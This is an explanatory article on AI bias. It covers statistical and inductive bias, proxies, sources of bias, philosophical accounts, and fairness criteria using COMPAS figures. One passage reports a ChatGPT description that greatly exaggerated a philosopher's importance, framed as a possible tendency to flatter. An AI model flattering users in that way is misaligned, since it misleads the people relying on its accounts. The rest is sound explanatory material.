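# What bias in AI systems is and how it is traced to its source

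## What "bias" means in statistics, machine learning and ethics

Bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic departure from some standard, such as accuracy or equal treatment, in the system's outputs, performance or effects. Well-known cases include face recognition software that makes more errors on women and people with darker skin, and programs for predicting reoffending that rate people of colour as higher risks than white people. Statisticians, computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers do not all mean the same thing by "bias".

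The definition above is close to the one in *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021). It implies that calling a system biased requires naming the standard it is judged by. The paper's running example is a university that uses past students' records to predict which new students will succeed. The predictions are biased by a statistical standard if they systematically depart from the past record, and by a moral standard if they depend illegitimately on a student's gender, even if they match the record perfectly. The same code could be unbiased at one university and biased at another, because the students and the purposes differ.

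### How a model is made

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a mathematical function that developers fit to data instead of writing out by hand. In the university's case, each past student is an example. An example consists of features, such as entry grades and courses taken, and a label, the recorded outcome. The developers also have to choose a target, the quantity the model will predict, which means defining "success" as something measurable, such as first-year grades or salary after graduation. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the predictions come close to the labels. Developers hold back some examples and test the model on them afterwards.

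Most leading models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these as layers of small processing units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells, joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, or weights, are parameters that the algorithm changes during training to reduce the network's errors. Nobody specifies the intermediate steps. In an image network, the early layers may come to respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces because that arrangement lowers the error.

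A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the label at each position is the next token. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

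*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. The next stage used 100 billion tokens focused on mathematics, code and question answering, and a third used another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, that included long documents. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. For the larger reasoning model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The institute released the data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different points in training, so researchers can measure the same behaviour at successive checkpoints and search the text the model was trained on before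 a change.

When a language model processes a sentence, it computes a vector, a long list of numbers called activations, for each token. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations differ with every input. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes two routes for information. One is the residual stream, the vector at a single position, which each layer updates in turn. The other runs through the attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. In a sentence that begins "The nurse said that", a head might carry information from "nurse" to the point where the model predicts a pronoun. Other blocks of neurons process the vector at each position separately.

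Concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how researchers found such a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. To test whether the direction influenced the output, the researchers forced its activation to ten times the normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Research on bias inside networks also needs both steps, finding a pattern of activations and then changing it, because a pattern can accompany a topic without affecting the answer.

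### Statistical bias

In statistics, bias is a property of an estimator, a procedure for working out an unknown quantity from a sample. If θ is the true value and θ̂ the estimate, then

bias = E[θ̂] − θ,

where E stands for the average over all the samples that the procedure might draw. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, imagines a survey of people's heights whose organisers pin the sign-up sheet near the top of a bulletin board. Tall people sign up more often, so the average tends to come out too high however many times the organisers repeat the survey. A random sample that happens to contain too many tall people is a different matter, since such errors cancel out over repeated samples. (Stinson applies "estimator bias" to the error of a single sample too, which is looser than the usual definition.) Collecting more data in the same way reduces the effect of bad luck and leaves the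 bias where it was.

Estimates also have variance, which is their spread around their own average. For squared error the two combine simply:

E[(θ̂ − θ)²] = bias² + variance.

Suppose one procedure has no bias and a variance of 9, while another has a bias of 1 and a variance of 4. Their expected squared errors are 9 and 5, so the biased procedure is more accurate. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) lists familiar ways to accept some bias in exchange for lower variance, such as discarding outliers, limiting the number of parameters and stopping training early. This tends to help when data are few or noisy, but the wrong bias can add more error than it removes. A procedure with both less bias and less variance would be better still.

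### Inductive bias and Mitchell's argument

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the word another meaning, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. He argued that a learner with no such bias could not generalise at all. Gordon and desJardins quote and broaden his definition in a 1995 survey of how learning systems select their biases.

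Suppose a learner has to predict whether patients recover, knowing only whether each patient takes medicine A and whether they take medicine B. These two yes/no features give four possible cases, and the learner has seen three of them.

| Takes A | Takes B | Observed | "Recovers with either medicine" | "Recovers with exactly one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no recovery | no recovery | no recovery |
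| yes | no | recovery | recovery | recovery |
| no | yes | recovery | recovery | recovery |
| yes | yes | not yet seen | recovery | no recovery |

There are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, since each of the four cases has two possible outcomes. Three observations eliminate fourteen. The remaining two fit all three observations but give opposite answers for a patient who takes both medicines. Someone might prefer "either" because it is simpler, or "exactly one" because the two drugs are known to interact badly. Both reasons come from outside the observations, and a learner without any such reason has no basis for choosing between the two rules.

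The same is true of larger problems. With *n* yes/no features there are 2ⁿ possible cases, and after a learner has seen *m* different ones, 2 to the power (2ⁿ − *m*) rules still fit. For any unseen case, exactly half of those rules predict yes. With ten features there are 1,024 cases, and a learner that has seen 1,000 of them still has more than 16 million rules to choose from. Mitchell's list of useful biases includes factual knowledge of the domain, knowledge of where the data came from and a preference for simplicity.

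Mitchell showed that a learner needs some preference among the rules that fit the training data, but his argument doesn't support any particular preference, so it doesn't show that social bias in AI is unavoidable or harmless. Waters and Honenberger point out that the rules that fit always include one that is wrong about every new case, so a bad preference can be worse than declining to predict. But a preference based on sound knowledge of the domain may make the predictions less biased, as measured by their accuracy.

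### Cognitive bias, social bias and proxies

In psychology, a cognitive bias is a systematic departure in reasoning from a standard such as logic or probability theory. For example, people may judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. It is quick, which helps in an emergency, but it can mislead. Some researchers, including Gerd Gigerenzer, argue that such shortcuts can improve accuracy when new situations differ considerably from those in which a person learned. Their reasoning is similar to that behind the bias-variance tradeoff.

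Social bias concerns groups of people, such as those defined by race, gender, age or dialect. In this sense, "bias" usually implies a moral wrong, but unequal treatment is not always wrong. For example, a hospital is right to give more care to patients at higher risk. It is hard to say which differences between people justify different treatment, and researchers have turned competing answers into mathematical fairness criteria that often cannot all be met at once.

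Waters and Honenberger try to unify these senses. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, they define bias as the violation of a symmetry standard, a requirement to treat or represent two things alike. On this view, a system can, and sometimes must, violate one standard to meet another. For example, a hiring model that exactly reproduces a discriminatory record has no statistical bias relative to that record, but it is socially biased if the standard is equal chances for equal qualifications. Fazelpour and Danks observe that the usual technical remedies reduce moral bias by introducing statistical bias.

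Removing race or gender from the data seldom solves the problem, because other variables can act as proxies, or stand-ins, for them. In the United States, zip codes can be a proxy for race, and so can alphabetical order. Stinson calculates from 2000 US census figures that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Stinson also recalls supervising an exam in a hall for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. Alphabetical sorting did no harm there, because these students had the same desks and lighting as everyone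 else.

### Three sources of bias in computer systems

An early and still influential classification comes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper "Bias in Computer Systems". A workshop report from the same year by Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996), *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, sets out the same framework. It reserves the word for a system that "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. An error that recurs without an unfair outcome does not qualify, and neither does an isolated injustice. The framework then divides biases by where they come from:

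- Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that exist independently of the system. Huff and Cooper found in 1987 that designers of educational software sometimes unknowingly made programs that suited males better than females.
- Technical bias comes from the way designers resolve technical problems. Punch-card voting systems in the United States combined an awkward interface with long written directions, and less educated voters were more likely to invalidate their own ballots.
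- Emergent bias appears only in use, often because the users differ from those whom the designers had in mind. Much American educational software rewarded competition, which put pupils from cultures that favour cooperation at a disadvantage.

These categories overlap more than the examples suggest. Stinson's test case is Street Bump, a smartphone app that detects bumps during car journeys and reports them to a system that allocates road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods have more smartphones and so send more reports. The inequality existed before the app, which points to preexisting bias. But the app also depends on particular hardware, and its designers misjudged who could use it, so the technical and emergent categories fit about equally well. Stinson recommends asking separately who is responsible for a bias and where in the system it lies. Finding a skewed dataset locates the bias but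 does not establish that the people who collected the data were careless.

### Bias in data, behaviour and representations

The question of where a bias is can mean many different things, as a hypothetical hiring model shows. A company fine-tunes a language model to score job applications, using 10,000 past applications labeled with the managers' decisions. The men and women in the record were equally qualified, but the managers hired 30% of the men and 20% of the women. By the standard that equally qualified people should have equal chances, the record has a data bias. An auditor could establish this from the record alone, before any model existed.

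Behavioural bias appears in a model's outputs. The auditor tests for it by giving the finished model pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a man's first name and the other a woman's. If the versions with women's names receive lower scores on average, the model violates a symmetry standard, which requires that the name make no difference. This test requires no access to the training data or the network.

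Representational bias is found in a model's activations. Suppose one direction in them corresponds to competence, and women's applications score lower along it than equally good applications from men. This violates the standard that equal qualifications should be represented equally. An auditor who finds only that the activations reveal an applicant's gender has weaker evidence of bias, because a model needs that information just to get pronouns right.

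Any of these biases can occur without the others. If the company adjusted the final scores until the paired applications received equal scores, the hiring record and the activations would still be as skewed as before. Or the record and the model could be fair, but the company could add a filter that rejects anyone with a gap in employment. If more women than men have such gaps, the complete system treats women worse even though the model does not.

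Post-training can similarly weaken the link between what a model represents and how it behaves. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their final post-trained versions and finds that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. For three of the six, it tracks the change using checkpoints from each post-training stage. An assistant that gives fairer answers than its base model may therefore still represent people in much the same way.

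### Stages at which bias can enter

Bias can enter before anyone collects data, when developers decide what to predict. Fazelpour and Danks consider a university that predicts student success, measured by first-year grades, in a place where minority students face extra difficulties in their first year. Those students lose out if the university uses the predictions for admissions or financial aid, but benefit if it uses them to decide who gets extra support.

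Data can bias a model in several ways. An accurate record of a discriminatory institution carries the discrimination into the model. A collection of celebrity photographs under-represents groups with few celebrities, and a face recognition model trained on it will probably perform worse on those groups. Some outcomes are missing from the data. For example, a university never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. In label bias, the recorded outcome is a skewed measurement. If a label includes a teacher's informal judgement, two students who performed equally well can have different labels, and decisions based on those labels can create a new inequality.

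At the modelling stage, much depends on what developers choose to optimise. Average accuracy gives the most weight to the largest group, even though it looks like a neutral choice. In a population of 900 people from a majority and 100 from a minority, a model that is right about 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority has an overall accuracy of 91.5%, which is higher than that of a model that is right about 90% of each group. Developers of language models make similar choices, including which text to filter out before pretraining and which answers to reward in post-training.

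A model can also become biased when it is used in a new setting. One trained on students at a small private university in the United States may fail at a large public university in China, where different things cause success. Staff may also misread the output, for instance by treating a prediction of who will drop out as a prediction of who will get low grades. Over time, using the model also changes the student population, because decisions about support affect which students stay and succeed. Their records may then become training data for the next model.

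## Philosophical arguments about whether a machine can be biased

Philosophers have proposed several general accounts of bias in the past decade, and on the main ones a machine can itself be biased. On these accounts, "biased software" is not just a loose way of talking about biased programmers or skewed data. People call coins, referees, newspapers and hiring software biased, and since a coin has no opinions, the word cannot always imply a prejudiced mind. Philosophers disagree about whether calling a machine biased is always a criticism.

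### Bias as departure from a standard

In 2017 David Danks and Alex John London proposed that "bias" means deviation from a standard. By this definition, a machine can be biased. Kitchen scales that always read 20 grams too high deviate from the standard of accuracy, whatever their maker intended.

Defining bias as deviation from a standard covers too much. Waters and Honenberger object that every crime would count as a bias, since it deviates from the standard of legal behaviour. So would an athlete's failure to make a team, even if only 2% of those who try out succeed. Requiring the deviation to be systematic helps a little because it rules out the isolated crime, but the definition would still wrongly count a burglar as biased for breaking the law every week.

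*Bias* (Kelly, 2022) defines a bias, when the word is used as a criticism, as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. The norm can be moral, practical or epistemic (about what to believe). A judge whose verdicts favour one race departs from a norm of impartiality, and someone who ignores unwelcome evidence departs from the norm of believing what the evidence supports. A genuine norm must have real authority, so breaking an arbitrary rule that somebody has adopted is not enough to count as bias.

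One attraction of this account is that it explains why arguments about bias are hard to settle. Johnson (2024) notes in *Varieties of Bias* that people who accept different norms will disagree about who is biased, and that each will find that their own conduct meets their own norms. That would explain the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. Similarly, developers who judge a model by its accuracy and critics who judge it by its effects on different groups can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model is biased.

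Kelly's account also has awkward cases. Someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a standard, and so does someone who makes the same mistake in every long division, but neither seems biased. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the case of a basketball referee who always penalises the player with the ball in a collision, even when a defender committed the foul by stepping sideways into that player's path. The referee makes this mistake equally often against both teams. This looks like incompetence, but Kelly's account implies that the referee is biased.

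Kelly answers that the account is an "explication", the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for a more precise replacement for an everyday concept, which may differ from ordinary usage at the edges. The reviewer is unconvinced because the account also makes every habitual error of logic a bias, which is a large departure from ordinary usage.

The symmetry standard, which requires treating like cases alike, seems to handle these cases better. Kelly holds that typical biases violate it. The referee meets the standard by treating both teams alike, but would fail it by making the same mistake only against visitors. Someone who mispronounces "Gödel" also meets it, because they aren't treating two similar things differently. A biased coin fails because it favours one side. It is still difficult to say which cases are alike, since people often disagree on moral grounds about which differences are relevant.

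The coin also raises the question of whether "bias" has a neutral sense. Kelly thinks it does, since nobody criticises a coin by calling it biased. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, is suspicious of the idea of a non-pejorative sense, and Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) rejects Berker's suggestion that all such uses are misuses. If Berker is right, an auditor who labels a measured difference "bias" has already criticised the system and should give the reader a reason. On Kelly's view, the auditor can report a departure from symmetry as bias and leave open whether it is objectionable.

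A biased process can also have an unbiased outcome. A survey confined to one city is a biased way to learn about the United States, but its results will be unbiased if the city happens to match the country. A review of Kelly's book (Public Discourse, 2023) gives an example of the reverse, in which a philosopher asks ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of their work and the result greatly exaggerates its importance. If the process really was random, the misleading description is bad luck, and only repeated requests could reveal a tendency to flatter.

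### Three ways for an AI system to be biased

Waters and Honenberger apply the symmetry standard to AI and ask when violating it matters. An earlier version of their paper sorted AI biases into three classes. The published version uses the same three as reasons for finding a bias unacceptable, so an asymmetry can count as a bias and still be harmless.

A system may be biased because part of it misrepresents what it is supposed to represent. Suppose four field workers collect ecological data and one consistently records inflated values. About a quarter of the values in the dataset will be too high, and anything trained on it will inherit the error.

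Another meaning of "bias" is unfair treatment. A language model may associate "male" with "prostate" more strongly than it associates "female" with "prostate", and nobody should want to correct that. Waters and Honenberger consider the same asymmetry unacceptable when "doctor" replaces "prostate". The two patterns have the same form, so measuring the association can't by itself show which is unfair.

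The third reason is that a process departs from an ideal, such as the rules of logic or probability. For example, a language model may favour the most common answer in its training data over rarer but more accurate ones. People who use a system can have process biases too. Nurses who believe a diagnostic machine over physicians, even where its error rate is significant, trust the machine more than the evidence supports.

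A single case can be objectionable in more than one way. Waters and Honenberger describe a charity that has committed to ranking requests for food by severity of need, but puts requests from certain places at the bottom of the list. The charity breaks its own procedure and treats some applicants unfairly. Waters and Honenberger separate these faults because they call for different remedies. If the charity changed its written procedure to match its practice, it would no longer be breaking its own rules, but the applicants would be no better off.

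The error category is the least convincing part of this scheme. It treats any mismatch between a representation and reality as a broken symmetry, which readmits many of the cases that the symmetry standard was meant to exclude. One example is a language model that miscounts the letter "r" in "strawberry", which is hard to distinguish from a person being bad at long division. Waters and Honenberger point to a second asymmetry, between questions the model usually gets right and those it often gets wrong, but that standard would also make anyone who is better at history than at chemistry biased.

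### The objection that algorithms are only mathematics

Some AI researchers consider it a category mistake to call an algorithm biased. They argue that algorithms are mathematics and mathematics is neutral, so any bias must come from the data or from people. A public dispute in 2020 over a tool for sharpening photographs of faces was partly about this view.

Stinson partly agrees. "Exclusive or" is a logical operation, and its name doesn't make it elitist. But critics of biased algorithms usually mean a whole decision system in its social setting, such as the hiring software a company uses. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2019, uses the word this way, and such systems can obviously be biased. Computer scientists often use the word in a sense between bare logic and a whole system, to mean a set of rules for a specific task. The interesting question is whether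 algorithms in this sense can be biased.

The Toronto school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, which left those with Z surnames waiting. Distributing something scarce this way systematically favours people whose names come early. The bias could not have been removed by correcting the data, because the names were already accurate.

A defender of neutrality could answer that the bias lay in the use of the rule, not in the rule itself. That is a fair point about alphabetical order, which did no harm until the boards ran short of teachers. It works less well for algorithms with a built-in goal. Stinson's example, from work by Ghadiri and colleagues, is *k*-means, a standard method for sorting data points into *k* clusters. It places *k* centres so that the points are, in total, as close as possible to their nearest centre.

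Suppose 90 people belong to a large group, with 45 at position 0 on a line and 45 at position 10, while the 10 members of a small group are all at position 20. A clustering algorithm must place two centres so that the total distance from people to their nearest centre is as small as possible. If it puts one centre in each group, the total is 450, because members of the large group are on average 5 away from their centre. If it puts both in the large group, at 0 and 10, the total is only 10 × 10 = 100. The algorithm therefore chooses the second arrangement, in which only the small group is away from a centre. (Standard *k*-means uses squared distances, which shifts one centre slightly but produces the same clusters.) Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective so that each group gets a centre. The data stay the same, so the difference in how the small group fares comes entirely from the choice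 of what to minimise.

Stinson finds a similar fault in the grading of British school-leavers in 2020. After final exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, an algorithm adjusted teachers' grades to bring them into line with earlier years. If no pupil at a school had ever earned an A*, the highest grade, the model could not predict one for a current pupil, however good the pupil's own record. On average, the adjustment helped pupils at private schools and hurt those at state schools in poor neighbourhoods. Stinson attributes the unfairness to tying each pupil's grade so closely to the school's past results, when a grade is supposed to reflect individual achievement. In Stinson's view, it was reasonable to use the historical results and to correct for a school's habit of generous marking.

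These cases show that the design of an algorithm can create or worsen a bias even when the data are accurate. Stinson's argument does not depend on a formula favouring anyone apart from its use, and these cases do not show that one does. Calling an algorithm oppressive requires more evidence. Stinson uses three conditions from the philosophers Shen-yi Liao and Bryce Huebner: the thing must be biased in the same direction as an oppressive system, that system must have helped to cause it, and it must support the system. The grading algorithm clearly meets the first and third conditions, because it disadvantaged poorer pupils and some of them lost university places as a result. On the second, Stinson says only that the class system "likely" shaped the design.

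### The objection that bias requires prejudice or intent

Calling a person biased often means accusing them of prejudice. A program has no attitudes towards anyone, and its programmers may have meant well, so there can seem to be no one to accuse.

Stinson answers partly by distinguishing where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. Responsibility comes in degrees. A politician who draws electoral districts to weaken certain voters discriminates on purpose, whereas the Toronto boards did so by accident. Recklessness and negligence fall between these. The philosopher Heather Douglas defines recklessness as knowingly creating an unreasonable risk. Negligence is being unaware of a risk that one should have known about. Stinson's example of negligence is a 2016 paper by Wu and Zhang, who trained a classifier to detect "criminality" from photographs of faces. Stinson argues that they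 should have known that police and courts often discriminate in deciding whom to suspect and convict. These are all judgements about people, and none of them is needed to establish that the classifier treats some innocent people worse than others.

Someone who thinks prejudice is part of the meaning of "bias" could reply that this argument assumes what it should prove. Gabbrielle Johnson's functional account offers a more direct answer, because she questions whether human bias always involves a prejudiced belief.

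Evidence usually fits more than one conclusion, and Johnson defines a bias as whatever systematically leads a thinker or a program to one of them. For example, a shaded disc on a page could be a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below. People normally see the bump because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. Nobody decides to make this assumption, and few people know that they make it. Johnson's concept of bias is close to Mitchell's inductive bias, but Johnson extends it to human minds and social groups.

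Johnson then imagines three evaluators who reject Mary's application for graduate study in mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought. Ms. O sincerely supports equality but feels that Mary is somehow unsuitable. MatGPT is a program trained on records of which past students went on to successful careers in mathematics, most of them men. All three go from the information that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable, though only Mr. T openly believes the stereotype. Johnson holds that the three share a bias but differ in how it works and what might correct it. For example, an argument might change Mr. T's mind but would not affect MatGPT.

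Johnson's earlier paper *Algorithmic Bias* (2020) uses a toy model to show how a program can act on a stereotype that nobody has written into it. The program predicts whether people are good with computers from their age. It stores a set of people whom somebody has already labelled as good or bad with computers. To classify a new person, it finds the five stored people closest in age and takes a majority vote. If most of the older people in the data have the label "bad", the program will usually give a new older person the same label. It then behaves as if it had a rule about older people, although its code contains only a distance calculation and a vote.

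Johnson calls this a "truly implicit" bias and suggests that people can have it too. A colleague might believe that older people are as good with computers as anyone else, yet step in to help the elderly Jan join a video call without being able to say why. An unconscious stereotype might explain this, but the colleague might also be doing something like the program's vote, comparing Jan with similar people they have encountered. If a person can be biased in this way, a program's lack of beliefs doesn't show that it can't be biased.

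The argument is persuasive when the system responds to age or gender. Johnson also considers an evaluator, Dr. R, who looks only at test scores and avoids information about gender. Suppose women score lower because they have less access to test preparation. Johnson suggests that Dr. R's method may then amount to gender bias, provided that this wider pattern also explains why the method excludes women. This claim is more contestable, because one could equally say that the bias lies in the access to preparation, or in the test, and that Dr. R passes it on.

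The functional account is also very broad. Johnson holds that bias exists wherever there is induction, so every learning system is biased, and accepts that separating harmful biases from useful ones requires a further theory. Kelly instead objects in *In Defense of Bias* that many of the clearest cases of bias are not best understood as responses to inconclusive evidence. A referee who plainly sees a home player commit a foul and lets it go seems to be such a case, since the evidence was conclusive. Johnson had proposed that the two accounts fit together. For example, a hungry donkey has no reason to prefer either of two identical bales of hay, so a systematic preference for the left one both breaks a symmetry and settles a question that the evidence left open. Neither account makes intent a condition of bias.

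### The objection that the word imposes a contested morality

The last objection accepts that machines can be biased and is about when people may call them biased. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that calling an algorithm biased, at least in laws, official guidelines and activism, amounts to a moral demand that others repair the algorithm, compensate people or limit its use. The paper holds that those who exercise power over others may make such demands only if nobody could reasonably disagree with them. Otherwise they impose their own will, like someone who demands that strangers keep the Sabbath. The restriction does not apply to a philosophy class, or to a chief executive who decides that the company's own product is too biased to release.

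A disagreement is reasonable only if both sides have equally good evidence and adequate moral motivation, and still disagree after reasoning flawlessly. The paper argues that a dispute about the theory of evolution fails this test, but that disputes about distributive justice (who should have how much of what) can pass it. For example, egalitarians think that inequality is always bad in at least one respect, while sufficientarians care mainly that everyone has enough. Many libertarians object to a distribution only if it results from force, theft or deception.

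The paper's central example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Trained staff detect 90% of the cases that need a specialist, both in an ethnic group, M, and among everyone else. An algorithm detects 97% in group M and 100% among everyone else. Everyone is better off with the algorithm, but it creates a gap between the groups. An egalitarian can object to this gap. A sufficientarian may not, because 97% is probably good enough, and a libertarian can point out that nobody used force or deception. The paper concludes that a regulator should not call this algorithm biased.

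If the figure for group M were 89%, the algorithm would give these patients worse care than they already get, below the standard that doctors have a duty to meet. Sufficientarians would say that the patients no longer have enough. Libertarians could call using the algorithm on them deception, since patients expect the normal standard of care. Utilitarians could point out that using it only for patients outside group M would benefit some people and harm nobody. Using it on everyone would be wrong on all these views, so in this case a regulator may call the algorithm biased.

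A harder version adds an unjust background. Members of M make up at least 20% of people with diabetes but only 7.3% of those whom staff refer to specialists, because discrimination has pushed many of them into insecure work and they cannot afford time off for screening. For every 100 earlier referrals, the 97% algorithm makes about 111. Of these, 7.9 are for members of M, up from 7.3, but their share of all referrals falls to 7.1%. This would count as algorithmic bias under many definitions because it widens an unjust gap. The paper replies that not everyone who adds to a structural injustice acts wrongly. For example, a family may blamelessly contribute to segregation by selling its house before prices fall. It is also debatable whether a clinic that adopts a diagnostic tool is responsible for discrimination in employment.

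One objection is that libertarians could veto almost any claim of bias, even the claim that a program is biased when it rejects a black applicant for a loan and accepts a white one with an identical risk profile. The paper answers that libertarianism is a theory of when force is justified, so a libertarian can condemn such discrimination and oppose it by social pressure. Anyone who sees nothing wrong with it would have to explain away the harm and the disrespect.

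This objection is strong when a definition of "bias" assumes one theory of justice and the result is presented as a technical finding. If a guideline defines an algorithm as biased whenever it compounds existing inequities, then someone who calls the 97% algorithm biased on that basis has taken a side in a moral dispute, perhaps without noticing.

But the argument restricts only moral demands, and much of what auditors say about bias is descriptive. A report that the algorithm detects 97% of cases in one group and 100% in the other is true on any theory of justice. The paper allows for purely descriptive uses of the word "bias", though it warns that people will hear a criticism anyway. The requirement also seems to apply to a bank or hospital that decides people's cases by algorithm, because it exercises power over them and they may reasonably reject the standard it has chosen.

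The paper's own definition also has a gap. Under it, an algorithm is biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, its use violates even the most permissive reasonable standard of justice, and its users are clearly shirking their responsibilities. The accuracy condition makes sense for a medical test, but alphabetical order predicts nothing, so it cannot be less accurate for any group. The definition would therefore count the Toronto procedure as unbiased whether or not it was fair to make those pupils wait.

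### What a claim of bias has to state

Waters and Honenberger recommend that anyone who calls a system biased specify which symmetry standard it violates, whether the violation is undesirable, and why. The arguments about algorithms and justice are a reason to specify the system and the comparison too. "Alphabetical order is biased" is false or meaningless, but someone can check the claim that the way the boards assigned pupils to classes during a teacher shortage was biased against pupils with late surnames.

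Which applicants are compared matters just as much. The paper on public justification describes a bank whose algorithm grants loans to members of an ethnic minority less often than to the majority. The gap disappears among applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history. But the differences in those factors result from discrimination in schools, housing and work, and the algorithm adds to the inequality of wealth. One could make at least three claims about this system.

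| Standard | Comparison | Does the algorithm meet it? | What a critic or defender must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | All minority applicants and all majority applicants | No | That the two groups should get loans at the same rate even if their risk of default differs |
| Equal treatment of equal finances | Applicants from both groups with the same financial record | Yes | That a bank may rely on a record shaped by past injustice |
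| No worsening of unjust inequality | The gap in wealth with and without the algorithm's decisions | No | That the bank is responsible for a gap which others created |

Statistics can settle whether the algorithm meets the first two standards. The third also requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and a judgement that the existing inequality is unjust. Every entry in the last column needs a moral or legal argument. A critic and a defender of the bank could therefore agree on all the measurements and still disagree about whether the algorithm is biased, but they would know which step they disagree about.

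## Mathematical definitions of bias and why they conflict

Whether a bank's loan algorithm looks biased depends on which applicants one compares, and in what respect. Computer scientists have expressed such comparisons as formulas. *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) mentions a 2018 survey that lists 21 of them. Many require a statistic, such as an error rate, to be the same for every group. But when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, several of the most natural statistics cannot all be equal across groups unless the predictions are perfect. Researchers proved this soon after a public dispute about software that many American courts use to predict reoffending.

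### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. It works from a questionnaire, and race is not one of its inputs. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, published an analysis of the county's scores from 2013 and 2014. Its journalists counted people as reoffenders if they had a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. They treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, and the percentages are calculated from them.

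| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate (share scored higher risk) | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders scored higher risk) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
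| False negative rate (share of reoffenders scored low risk) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value (share of those scored higher risk who reoffended) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than black ones to have a low score.

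Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion. The company argued that a higher-risk score was about equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica replied that it had also found that about 60% of people with higher-risk scores reoffended, whatever their race, but that the score's mistakes affected the two groups differently. The two sides therefore agreed on the main figures but not on which of them measured bias.

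*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building ProPublica's two-year dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains.

### The main group criteria

Let *A* be a person's group, *Y* the outcome (1 for someone who reoffends), *S* the score and Ŷ the prediction (1 for someone the algorithm flags as higher risk). P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) then means the share of group *a* that the algorithm flags. The best-known criteria are these:

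- Equal selection rates, or demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group.
- Equal error rates, or equalized odds: the false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), is the same for every group, and so is the false negative rate, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a).
- Equal predictive value, or predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) is the same for every group.
- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) is the same for every group at each score *s*. If the scores are probabilities, a stricter version also requires this share to equal *s*, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend.

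Demographic parity does not depend on the actual outcome, so it is easy to measure. American regulators use a loose form of it, the four-fifths rule, to examine hiring. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it well suited to jobs and university admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

Error rates and predictive value matter to different people. A defendant who will not reoffend might ask how likely the algorithm is to flag such a person, which is the false positive rate. A judge with a flagged defendant needs to know how likely that defendant is to reoffend, which is the predictive value.

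Calibration and predictive parity are similar, but one can hold without the other. Suppose scores of 0.6 and 0.9 both count as higher risk, and both are accurate in every group. If everyone flagged in one group has a score of 0.6 and everyone flagged in another has 0.9, the groups' predictive values are 60% and 90%. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and also met predictive parity at the cut-off ProPublica used.

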